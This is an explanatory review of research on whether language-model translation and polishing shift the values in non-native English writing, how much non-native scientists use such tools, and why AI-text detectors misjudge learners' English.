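# How language-model translation and polishing may change the values in non-native English writing

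## What it means for a writing tool to change a text's values

Many people who grew up speaking another language write in English, and a growing number of them use a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to translate a draft, correct its grammar or make it read more smoothly. These tools change wording, but it is much less clear whether they also change the values a text expresses, meaning what it presents as good, normal or owed to others, and which side it takes. If they do, and if the changes go in the same direction for many writers, non-native English writers could end up publishing opinions and priorities they never held. Researchers have measured the effect on style many times, but the effect on values far less often, and seldom in the writing of the people who rely on these tools most.

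### Where a model's habits come from

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece from all the text so far, the software draws one of the likelier pieces and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, and at this stage it only continues whatever text it is given. They then train it on examples of good responses to instructions, and usually also on judgements about which of two responses is better. This second phase, called instruction training, makes the model usable as an assistant but also leaves it with habits.

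Some of the changes a writing tool makes are habits of tone. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models from 2024 a chunk of a human text, asked each to write the next 500 words in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, ...") at 5.3 times the human rate, and nouns built from verbs or adjectives at about twice the human rate. The Llama 3 models without instruction training stayed close to human rates, which suggests that this training is the cause. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) offers a similar explanation as a hypothesis, and adds that a model can write very like people in one genre and much less so in another.

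Others are habits of opinion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on two public instruction datasets, neither made to teach a view on immigration. At intervals during training, they asked the models questions such as whether to stop immigration. One dataset, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5. Training on it raised a small Llama model's probability of answering neutrally on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of training steps. The other, Alpaca, is a synthetic collection of everyday tasks. Training on it barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

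Training can also exaggerate a lean already in the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in known proportions and trained open models with seven to eight billion parameters on the mixture. On questions the training had covered, the models sided with the majority group more often than that group's share of the data would predict, though much less so when they reasoned before answering.

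In both experiments, models answer opinion questions. A model that leans one way when asked about immigration won't necessarily push someone else's essay in that direction, and which way commercial models lean is a separate question.

### Translation, polishing and suggestion

Writers can use a model at different stages. In translation, the writer drafts in a first language and the model writes all of the English. In polishing, the model corrects or rewrites an existing English text. In suggestion, the model offers text while the writer is still composing, and the writer accepts it, changes it or ignores it. Suggestions range from a few words of autocomplete to a whole message, and *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) examines whole messages.

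A finding about one use of a model does not carry over to another. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had expert translators mark unnaturally literal passages in machine translations between English and Chinese and from German to English. When GPT-4 translated, more than a fifth of the text was marked in 43% of its documents. When it then polished its own translations, that share of documents fell to 25%. Adding the same demand for natural prose to the translation request did not reliably help, so the task a user sets affects the output in ways that asking for a style does not.

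### Grammar, style, framing and stance

Some changes to a text are deeper than others. Correcting "she have" to "she has" changes only grammar. Replacing "a lot of" with "numerous" changes style, which covers vocabulary, formality and rhythm. Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to present and which evaluative terms to use for them. Stance is whether the text is for, against or neutral on a question. Bhatia and colleagues use the same three categories of stance and treat stance as the visible sign of an underlying value. This seems right but incomplete, because the values a text expresses can also change while its stance stays the same, and those changes are the easiest to miss.

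Here is an invented example. An applicant to a university writes:

> My parents decided I should study medicine, and I was glad to obey.

A model asked to improve the English returns:

> With my parents' support, I chose to study medicine.

The first sentence had no grammatical error to fix. The second is shorter and sounds more like an application essay. In both, the applicant studies medicine with the parents' approval and everyone seems content, so a reader checking only the stance towards medicine would find it favourable each time. But in the original the parents decide and obeying them makes the applicant glad, while in the revision the applicant chooses and the parents support the choice. An applicant who considers deference to parents a virtue has lost the only part of the sentence that expressed it.

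*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper about Hakka language and culture, argues more generally that a rewrite can keep roughly the same facts and still change the social relationships that the wording conveys. Kinship terms and forms of politeness often convey these relationships, but editors tend to trim them to make the English smoother.

The documented cases are small. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, ran a German short story through DeepL, a neural translation program. A young man recalls that his mother used to make him dinner at half past two in the morning, and adds "Ich fand das ganz selbstverständlich". DeepL translated this as "I took it for granted". When Sharkey changed the mother to a father and left the quoted sentence alone, DeepL gave "I thought it was completely natural". Both translations are defensible,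 but only the first implies that the son failed to appreciate what his parent did. Sharkey attributes the difference to associations in the human translations that DeepL learned from. A few hand-picked passages can't establish that DeepL does this regularly, but they show that a small change in wording can change the framing.

A rewrite can also reverse a text's position. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) tested a language model on an excerpt from the 2015 speech in which Angela Merkel defended admitting refugees to Germany. It reports that one output turned her commitment into a call to limit immigration "for humanitarian reasons". Of 20 outputs, 5 stayed close to the values of the original. The excerpt is from a single famous and contested text, chosen as a stress test, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary editing.

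In practice the four kinds overlap. If "the government must act" becomes "policymakers may wish to consider acting", a copyeditor might call this a change in tone, while a political opponent would see a retreat from the writer's position.

### Value drift

Value drift is a systematic change in the values a text expresses after a tool has processed it. To count as drift, the changes must share a common direction, and the writer must not have asked for them. (Bhatia and colleagues use the same phrase for changes in a model's own stances during training.) Each condition rules out changes that would otherwise look like drift.

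The change has to be systematic, because a model's output varies from run to run and one bad rendering may be an accident. The medicine example would count only if the same tool kept turning obligations into choices across many texts.

Drift also has to have a common direction. An editing program that strengthens whatever position it finds would make supporters' texts more supportive of a policy and opponents' texts more opposed. That change is systematic, but the average position stays the same. Suppose each text is scored on some value before processing (*v*) and after (*v′*). Drift means that the average of the differences *v′ − v* is reliably above or below zero. Homogenization, where texts by different people become more alike, means that the *v′* scores lie closer together than the *v* scores did. Either can happen without the other, since texts can all shift by the same amount and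 stay as varied as before, or become more alike while their average stays the same.

Comparing the same text before and after revision (a paired design) is the natural way to look for a change in values, because author and topic stay fixed. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021 and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three commercial models. They placed each draft in an "embedding space", a numerical map on which texts of similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved the essays a short distance in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. This fits the first two conditions, but the map blends vocabulary, tone and argument, so movement on it doesn't by itself show a change in values.

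Finally, the writer must not have asked for the change. If someone tells the model to make a complaint more conciliatory and it does, it has followed the writer's instructions. This condition is the hardest to apply, because requests are vague. A writer who asks the model to "fix the grammar" is surely not asking it to replace obedience with choice, but one who says "improve this" might be.

### What human translators and editors already do

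These changes predate language models. Linguists have known for decades that translated text differs from text first written in the same language, and they call the difference translationese. According to *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (2016), Martin Gellerstam coined the term in 1986 to describe a statistical pattern, not to criticize bad translation. Translations tend to be simpler, more standardized and more explicit than originals, and they keep some traits of the source language, according to the summary in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang, 2019). *Lost in Translationese?* (2023) distinguishes two opposing tendencies: interference, where features of the source language appear in the translation, and over-normalizing, where the translator removes oddities that were in the original.

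Even translation experts struggle to tell translated documents from originals, but simple classifiers do it well, according to Kunilovskaya (2026) in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*. *On the Similarities Between Native, Non-native and Translated Texts*, by Rabinovich, Nisioi and colleagues (2016), compared European Parliament speeches by native English speakers, speeches by members using English as a second language, and speeches that professionals had translated into English. Using only the frequency of function words such as "of" and "which", a classifier told native from translated passages with almost 99% accuracy, and native from non-native passages equally well. The second-language speeches and the translations also resembled each other more than either resembled native English. Both used "moreover" about four times as often as native speakers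 did. A fluent non-native writer's English therefore differs measurably from native English before any software changes it.

Machine output has the same trait. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) reviews research in which classifiers separate language-model translations from human-written text almost perfectly. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that machine translations are also less varied in structure than human ones, and *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human review does not remove the traces of machine translation.

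These studies all counted words and sentence structures, not values. But they show that a process can leave a regular mark on thousands of texts without any single reader noticing. They also provide a standard of comparison for value drift. If a model's English version of an essay sounds more individualistic than the Korean original, a professional translator's version might too.

### When a change is help

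Some writers want to sound like an English-language journal because a reviewer told them to fix their English, and a model that does so in seconds helps them. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compares such assistance in science to editorial services, and regards it as neither inherently harmful nor inherently beneficial. That seems a fair starting point, at least for a methods section. Application essays, opinion pieces and family letters can lose more through such editing.

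Abdulhai and colleagues cite a working norm among copyeditors, which is to make small, targeted edits and keep the author's voice. A stricter test would be whether the writer would keep the change after seeing both versions side by side and having the difference explained. The edit has helped if the writer says it expresses what they meant, but not if they object, "No, I did obey them, and I'm proud of it."

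The test works poorly for two kinds of writer. The first is a non-native writer who may catch a wrong fact at once but miss the difference between "support" and "decided". *Voice Under Revision* (2026) observes that models rework wording and register fluently, often without leaving clear traces. The second notices the change but keeps it because the admissions office or the journal seems to expect it. This writer agreed to the change, but some of the pressure to accept it came from the institution and would have existed with a human editor too.

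Sounding native can conflict with staying faithful to the original. Kunilovskaya suggests that a translation with no translationese at all may border on adaptation, in which the translator changes the message to suit a new audience. If so, the most natural-sounding English version of a text warrants a closer check than a slightly stiff one.

### From one text to public writing

Drift reaches public writing only if four things happen in sequence. People must use the tool, the tool must shift the values in their texts, the writers must keep the shift, and this must happen to enough texts to change the overall body of writing that readers see.

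Any of these links can fail. In a writing experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues with native English speakers in the United States, 12 of the 55 participants who had access to a model refused to let it generate their essay at all. A writer can also reject a suggestion or restore the original phrase. But use, shift and retention can occur together, at least in a controlled setting. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* cites an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which autocomplete led Indian participants to adopt American patterns in both the style and the cultural content of their texts. That experiment does not test the last link.

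A rough calculation shows why the last link matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of texts pass through a tool, that the tool moves each by one point on a ten-point scale from duty to personal choice, and that writers keep half of the movement. The average text then moves 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.15 points, which ordinary differences between authors and topics could easily hide. But usage is uneven, and the shift could be several times larger in a genre where nearly every applicant polishes the same kind of essay with the same few models. The calculation also leaves out imitation. *Voice Under Revision* raises the possibility that people will begin to write in anticipation of AI editing once it becomes expected, in which case a text could carry the shift without passing through a model.

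## How much more non-native writers use language models

Evidence from scientific writing suggests that non-native English writers use language models more than native writers do, though not by a huge margin. Nearly all of this evidence comes from word counts, which can show how much published text resembles model output but not whether using a model changed anyone's values.

### Estimating use from word frequencies

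Programs that label single texts as human or AI-generated make too many mistakes to serve as a counting method. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), which looked at peer reviews for AI conferences, instead estimated the share of model text in a whole collection without deciding which reviews contained it. The researchers gave a model the same instructions that human reviewers had received, so that they had model-written reviews to set beside human ones. They counted how often words occurred in each set, and then treated the collection they wanted to study as a mixture:

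observed text = (1 − α)P + αQ

P is the word frequencies in human text, Q is the word frequencies in model text, and α is the share of model text. Fitting α means trying values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one that makes the observed words most probable. The researchers first checked the method on artificial mixtures of human and model text for which they knew α.

Suppose a word occurs in 2% of human sentences, 10% of model sentences and 3.5% of the sentences in a collection. If α is the fraction of the collection's sentences that are model sentences, then 2(1 − α) + 10α = 3.5, so α = 1.5/8, or about 19%.

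Now suppose the collection comes from non-native writers who already used this word in 3% of their sentences before ChatGPT. The equation becomes 3(1 − α) + 10α = 3.5, and α falls to 0.5/7, or about 7%. More than half of the model use estimated earlier for the same texts was these writers' ordinary English.

A wrong value for Q also distorts the estimate. *Beyond Via* (2026) extends the mixture to several models and several prompts, because word preferences depend on both. If the writers in the toy case had used a newer model that puts the word in only 6% of its sentences, and their human baseline really was 2%, the true share would be 1.5/4, or 37.5%, twice the estimate based on an older model's vocabulary.

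Real estimates combine many words. For each sentence, the software computes how probable its set of words would be in human text and in model text, then weights these probabilities by 1 − α and α, respectively. Some words are very informative. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, had GPT-4o-mini rephrase journal abstracts from 2020, and "notably" was roughly 60 times more likely to appear in the rephrased abstracts than in the originals.

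It is easy to misread what α counts. It is the share of sentences that look model-written, which is neither the share of papers nor the share of authors who use a model. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, describe earlier tests in which light proofreading by a model raised the estimate by only about one percentage point. Restructured text gave estimates of around 50%, and fully generated text up to 97%. A writer who has a model fix the articles and prepositions in every paper will therefore hardly register. (Liu and colleagues had a language model proofread their own paper, which is the sort of use their method mostly misses.)

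### Whose English already looks like a model's

In the toy case, non-native writers' own English resembled model output more than other people's English did. In scientific abstracts, the opposite seems to be more common.

Wu and Yao divided journal papers into 234 groups by country and field. They first built one baseline from all the groups and applied it to papers from 2021. Because these papers predate ChatGPT, any estimate of language-model use above zero would be a coincidence of style. The estimate was about 0.09 for the United States and other English-dominant countries, and between 0 and 0.01 for countries such as Russia. Estimates varied even more by field, from below 0.01 in mathematics and physics to 0.17 in economics and the humanities. When Wu and Yao gave each group its own baseline, the standard deviation across groups fell from 0.052 to 0.016.

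For papers from 2025, Wu and Yao found that the common baseline overestimated AI use, relative to the group baselines, most in the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-dominant countries. It also overestimated use in China, though by less, and underestimated it in Russia, Brazil, Japan and Eastern Europe. They don't claim that their group baselines are free of bias. But if those baselines are even roughly right, a study that uses one baseline for everybody will tend to understate how much more non-native writers use models than native writers do.

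### Biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024

Liu and colleagues used one baseline for everybody. They applied the mixture estimate to the introductions and discussions of 2,059,622 biomedical papers accepted between 2021 and 2024, and sorted the papers by the country where the first author worked. The estimated AI share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking countries. The English-speaking countries presumably started higher because of the same coincidence of style that Wu and Yao measured.

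The estimates can be roughly corrected. If a group's human writing alone produces an estimate of α₀, then a true share *a* produces an estimate of *a* + (1 − *a*)α₀, and solving for *a* gives (estimate − α₀)/(1 − α₀). In the toy case α₀ is 12.5%, and the formula correctly turns 19% into 7%. With Liu and colleagues' figures, it gives about 16% for non-English-speaking countries and 12% for English-speaking ones. The formula is exact only for a single word, and it assumes that people's own style didn't change. Still, it suggests that the share was about a third higher in non-English-speaking countries, compared with an eighth higher in the raw figures.

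Liu and colleagues handled the problem with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the changes in the two groups and so cancels any constant difference in style. They compared 2021–2022 with 2023–2024, and controlled for journal, subfield and a few features of each paper, such as the number of authors. The AI share rose by roughly 0.078 in non-English-speaking countries and 0.055 in English-speaking ones, a difference of about 0.02. This is smaller than the gap at the end of the period, partly because the averages include early 2023, when few authors used the tools.

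The rise also tended to be larger in countries with weaker English. Across countries, its rank correlation with scores on the English Proficiency Index, which is based on a test that adults take, was −0.652 (a perfect inverse ranking would give −1). The increase was 0.035 in the Netherlands, which ranks first on the index, and 0.102 in China, which ranks 91st. A correlation between countries can't establish that the individuals with the weakest English use models most, but English skill probably has something to do with the pattern.

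Career stage mattered mainly for the last-named author, whom Liu and colleagues treat as the corresponding author. When this author was junior, with less than 15 years of publications, the AI share rose by 0.095 in non-English-speaking countries and 0.076 in English-speaking ones. When this author was senior, it rose by 0.073 in non-English-speaking countries, about the same as for junior authors in English-speaking ones. First authors usually write the draft, and their seniority made almost no difference in non-English-speaking countries (0.002). Liu and colleagues cautiously suggest that people who have to draft in a second language find language models useful regardless of experience.

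Institutional rank had about as large an effect as language. In non-English-speaking countries, the share rose by 0.059 in papers whose first author worked at one of the world's top 100 institutions for life sciences and medicine, and by 0.079 in the rest. In English-speaking countries, it rose by 0.061 in papers from outside the top 100.

The increase was much smaller in methods and results sections than in introductions and discussions. This bears directly on values because authors use introductions and discussions to explain why a problem matters and what should follow from the findings. A change of framing could do the most harm there, but word frequencies can't show whether the framing changed.

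### Preprints and abstracts

Cong and Zhu (2024) reached a similar result with a different method in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*. They had GPT-3.5 revise abstracts from before ChatGPT's release under six instructions, ranging from correcting the grammar to a comprehensive rewrite. They trained classifiers to tell the originals from the revisions, then ran them on the abstracts of 627,384 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and 2023. To allow for false positives, they subtracted the rate at which the classifiers flagged abstracts from before ChatGPT's release.

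By December 2023, 13.8% of abstracts looked revised by a language model, and the rate for authors working outside six English-speaking countries had overtaken the rate for those inside them. Cong and Zhu grouped authors using software that guesses ethnicity from names. The rate was nearly 25% for authors with East Asian names, about 18% for those with Muslim names and about 10% for those with Indian names, and it was lowest for those with British and other European names. Junior researchers' rate was almost three times that of senior researchers.

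East Asian names were also associated with deeper revision. With field, seniority and gender held constant, papers by authors with East Asian names had about 2.3 times the odds of a comprehensive rewrite compared with papers by authors with Western European names, but only 1.4 times the odds of a grammar correction. If this difference is real, it matters for value drift, because a comprehensive rewrite gives a model far more room to change what a text emphasizes. However, the result may not be reliable, because the classifiers were poor at telling the types of revision apart. On test abstracts, they correctly identified 63% of the comprehensive rewrites and only 18% of the grammar corrections.

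Changes in style also suggest that non-native writers use language models more. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 2.47 million articles by authors with Chinese names at Chinese institutions with 331,000 by authors with English names at American and British ones. In 2024 the abstracts in the Chinese group shifted towards longer words and simpler sentences more than those in the English group. Japanese and Korean authors showed much the same shift, and German and French authors hardly any. GPT-4o made the same changes when Lin and colleagues had it polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese authors had written in 2020.

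That is consistent with heavier use of models in countries whose languages are far from English, but it doesn't measure use. Lin and colleagues also found that polishing changed native and non-native abstracts by different amounts, so the style of two groups could shift unequally even if they used a model equally often.

### Country, name and first language

None of these researchers knew any author's first language. Liu and colleagues call a country English-speaking if at least 20% of its people speak English, which puts South Korea, Egypt and India in the same group as Britain. Cong and Zhu count everyone outside their six countries as non-native, including the Irish. A postdoc from Wuhan who works in Boston counts as a native writer if researchers go by affiliation, and a Californian called Chen whose grandparents spoke English at home counts as Chinese if they go by name.

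Mistakes like these mostly make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference between native and non-native writers is probably larger than the measured one. Liu and colleagues make this argument about immigrant researchers in English-speaking countries, and they got similar results when they sorted authors by the nationality their names suggested. But countries also differ in ways other than language, and pressure to publish may explain some of the apparent effect of English. First authors who had recently published a lot also showed larger increases, especially in non-English-speaking countries.

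Native writers may also be better at rewording model text until it can't be detected, and no study described here rules this out. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, say that their detection method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit model text. Such editing could account for the whole corrected gap in biomedicine. If both groups took 16% of their sentences from a model, and native writers reworded a quarter of theirs beyond recognition, the estimates would be 16% for non-native writers and 12% for native writers.

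Missing writers who reword a model's sentences would be a serious flaw in a count of users. It matters less for value drift, because they have at least had the chance to restore what they meant, while writers who leave the sentences alone publish whatever framing came with them. The estimates may be a better guide to how much model wording reaches readers than to how many people use a model.

A faster rise does not necessarily mean a higher level of use, since non-native writers might have started out with less help and only caught up. In biomedicine, their estimated share was also higher at the end. But the share in English-speaking countries was still 0.171, so a reader can infer very little about an author's first language from a model-sounding paragraph in a biomedical paper.

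### Outside science

There are good estimates of how much people use language models in other kinds of writing, but almost no data on the writers' first language. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture method to texts from January 2022 to September 2024. By the end of that period, models had written or substantially modified about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in press releases from United Nations country teams. The figure was just under 10% in LinkedIn job posts by small firms, but those data stop in October 2023.

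Liang and colleagues could divide the complaints only by area. The share written with language models was 19.9% in places with fewer college graduates, compared with 17.4% in places with more, and 18.2% in highly urbanized places, compared with 10.9% elsewhere. Immigrants could be part of the reason for the urban difference, but so could many other factors.

The United Nations releases are more relevant, because many of the staff who write them presumably work in English as a second language. Teams in Latin America and the Caribbean reached about 20%, while teams in other regions stayed between 11% and 14%. But English is also a second language in much of Africa and Asia, and teams there were in the lower range. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the sample covers 97 country teams with English-language websites and leaves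 out 33 whose websites had no English version.

In all four kinds of text, language-model use grew quickly in 2023, then more slowly or not at all. Liang and colleagues suggest that most of the likely users may already have adopted the tools, or that text from newer models may have become harder to recognize. These explanations have very different implications for 2026, and the data can't show which is right.

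*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) used records of conversations with AI systems to compare the share of users in each country who mostly wrote in English with the share of the population that knows English. People in Europe and the Americas tended to use English less than national skills would predict, while people in Asia, Oceania and Africa used it more. Use of another language stayed rare, often below a hundredth of the use of English, until models passed a certain score in that language on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. African languages were practically absent.

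So some people seem to talk to AI systems in a second language because the systems work badly in their first. But early adopters probably know more English than their compatriots, which would explain some of the pattern. These conversations also may not involve writing anything for others to read.

### What writers gain, and what it costs them to go without

Researchers who publish in a second language spend extra effort on reading, drafting, editing and revising. Liu and colleagues cite several studies of this burden, including a 2023 paper by Amano and others, *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*. Before language models, a scientist who needed help with English could pay a professional editor or use cruder translation software. A model is faster, costs little or nothing, and can explain its corrections at any hour.

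Kusumegi and colleagues tried to measure how many more papers researchers produce after they start using language models. Using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, they counted each author as an adopter from the first abstract that showed clear signs of a model. They then compared adopters' output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who showed no such signs. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv (a server for biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (mainly social science and law).

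The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, whom one would expect to gain most. It was 43.0% on arXiv, 89.3% on bioRxiv and 88.9% on SSRN. The increase for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN.

These numbers are probably too high as estimates of the tool's effect. An author who has a productive year posts more abstracts, which gives more chances to detect model use, so adoption will tend to appear in productive years whether or not it caused them. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on output and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

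Liu and colleagues found a much weaker link in biomedicine. A rise of 0.1 in a first author's AI share was associated with about a quarter of a paper more, and the link was somewhat stronger in non-English-speaking countries. This figure has a similar weakness, because they scored each author by the paper that looked most like model output in each period, and someone who writes more papers is more likely to have one with an extreme score.

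Writing more papers does not necessarily mean writing better ones. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for preprints without signs of language-model use, but a lower chance for preprints with them. Polished English used to be weak evidence of a careful author, and it is becoming less useful as evidence just as non-native writers have gained access to it.

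The quality of the help also varies with the fluency of the request. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) created 190,911 variants of real users' requests for writing help, varying the fluency of the English, and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetoric of the requests, but not the misspellings. The least fluent requests got clearly worse answers than the most fluent ones, so the writers with the most to gain from a model may be getting the worst answers from it.

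## Why AI detectors misjudge non-native English

AI detectors label individual texts as human or AI-generated. In 2023, seven popular detectors mistook, on average, more than half of a set of essays by English learners for AI output. Some current commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes on unaided writing, but the ones researchers can download for free give very different results for the same texts. Detectors respond to style and don't measure values, but if a researcher uses one to pick out AI-written texts and then compares their values with those of human texts, the detector's mistakes carry over into the comparison.

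### How predictable a text is

Many detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The software goes through the text and notes the probability that the model gave to each word before seeing it. If the *N* words of a text have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict as one in which every word was picked from 20 equally likely candidates.

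If the words in a four-word phrase have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the phrase's perplexity is about 2.8. Replacing the last word with an unusual one that has a probability of 1/64 lowers the product to 1/1,024 and doubles the perplexity to about 5.7.

Language models tend to produce text with low perplexity because they keep choosing likely words. People also produce such text when they stick to common words and simple sentences. After "the city has a big", most readers could guess "problem". A writer with a larger vocabulary might choose a less predictable word, but a learner has fewer options. Grammatical mistakes raise perplexity, since a model assigns "she have" a low probability. The most predictable English is therefore plain and correct, which is what many language students try to write.

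### Three families of detector

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into three families. The simplest use token statistics, which are averages over a text's words or word fragments (tokens). One such detector uses the average log-probability, which is perplexity in another form. Another ranks all possible next words and records the actual word's rank. These detectors label a text AI-generated if it scores as more predictable than some cutoff, whatever made it predictable.

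Zero-shot detectors also use a model's probabilities and need no labelled training examples, but they compare the text with a reference. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with alternatives that a model could have produced at the same points. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. An easy topic or a plain style should affect both sides of the comparison, so its influence should partly cancel out.

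Trained classifiers learn whatever features separate human from AI-generated writing in a large collection of labelled texts. Some of those features may have nothing to do with AI. If native speakers wrote nearly all the human examples, a classifier could learn to treat an English learner's habits as signs of AI.

### The TOEFL essays

The finding that detectors misjudge non-native writers goes back to *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023) by Weixin Liang, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, now a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. In March 2023 they ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, ZeroGPT and Originality.AI, on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. They found the TOEFL essays on a Chinese educational forum.

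On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

To test whether vocabulary was responsible, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them. Perplexity fell, and the average share of essays flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. This supports the vocabulary explanation, but not conclusively, because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays and flagging them was no longer clearly a mistake.

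They also looked at 1,574 papers accepted at an AI conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than the others, though the evidence was fairly weak (*p* = 0.035). This is compatible with the finding that American abstracts resemble model output more than Russian or Japanese ones do. That finding concerned words that chatbots favour, such as "notably", and a text can be very predictable without containing any of them.

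The gap of 56 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it can't all be attributed to first language, because the Chinese test-takers and American 13-year-olds also differed in age, topic and reason for writing. The samples were small, a limitation noted in the study, and most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

### Turnitin's reply

Turnitin, whose software many universities use, was not among the seven. Its chief product officer told The Markup, for the article *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), that the company had trained its detector on writing by multilingual students as well as by English speakers in several countries. According to Chambers and Kelley's *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026), Turnitin later reported that false positive rates for native and non-native writers differed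 significantly only in texts below its 300-word minimum. The company's own scientist makes the claim more generally in the title of his article, *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*.

The point about length is reasonable. An average over 100 words varies more by chance than an average over 1,000, so a short text is more likely to fall on the wrong side of a cutoff. When Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, it flagged shorter posts and posts with lower perplexity more often. But many exam answers, abstracts and cover letters have fewer than 300 words, so the company concedes the problem for much of what learners write. The company was also testing its own product.

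### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, provide a much larger independent test of two current detectors, using 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each application included five essays of 250 to 500 words. Three of the six admissions rounds took place before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. GPTZero confidently labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays from these rounds as AI-written, depending on the year. Pangram, another commercial detector, labelled no more than 0.1%. GPTZero was also one of the seven detectors in the TOEFL study, so either it has improved a great deal or these essays were much easier to classify.

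The error rate depends on what counts as a flag. Each applicant submitted five essays, and GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one for 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants. When Isley and colleagues also counted essays that Pangram labelled as a mixture of human and AI text, Pangram wrongly flagged 6.3% to 11.9% of applicants. A university that took "mixed" as a sign of cheating would have wrongly suspected these applicants.

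Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. This is reassuring, but they had few false positives to compare. GPTZero's average rate of 0.8% amounts to roughly 30 applicants, and if the flags fell evenly, only about six of them would have submitted an English test score. With so few cases, the study can rule out a rate near the 61% reported in 2023, but not one twice that of native speakers. Applicants to a competitive programme also probably write better English than most learners. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software.

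*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested the same two products on 200 human texts from a public benchmark, and neither flagged any of them. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. It doesn't show the rate for non-native writers, because the texts were a random set of Wikipedia articles and Reddit posts whose authors' first languages are unknown.

Good results for one detector don't mean that other detectors are accurate, or that the same detector is accurate in other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports false positive rates on Arabic text of 8% for Originality.AI and 38% for ZeroGPT.

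### When a model has polished the text

A detector's flag is harder to call a false positive if the writer had a model polish the draft. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes an experiment with letters to a dermatology journal from authors in the United States and three Asian countries. After a model polished the letters only to improve their readability, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, regardless of the authors' language background. Before polishing, detectors had classified 97% to 100% of the letters as human, according to *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025). Du and Koga object that the study treated authors at American institutions as native speakers.

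Detection scores also depend on which model edited the text. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* found that GPTZero's average AI score for human-written abstracts was about 20% after ChatGPT enhanced them and 56% after Gemini did.

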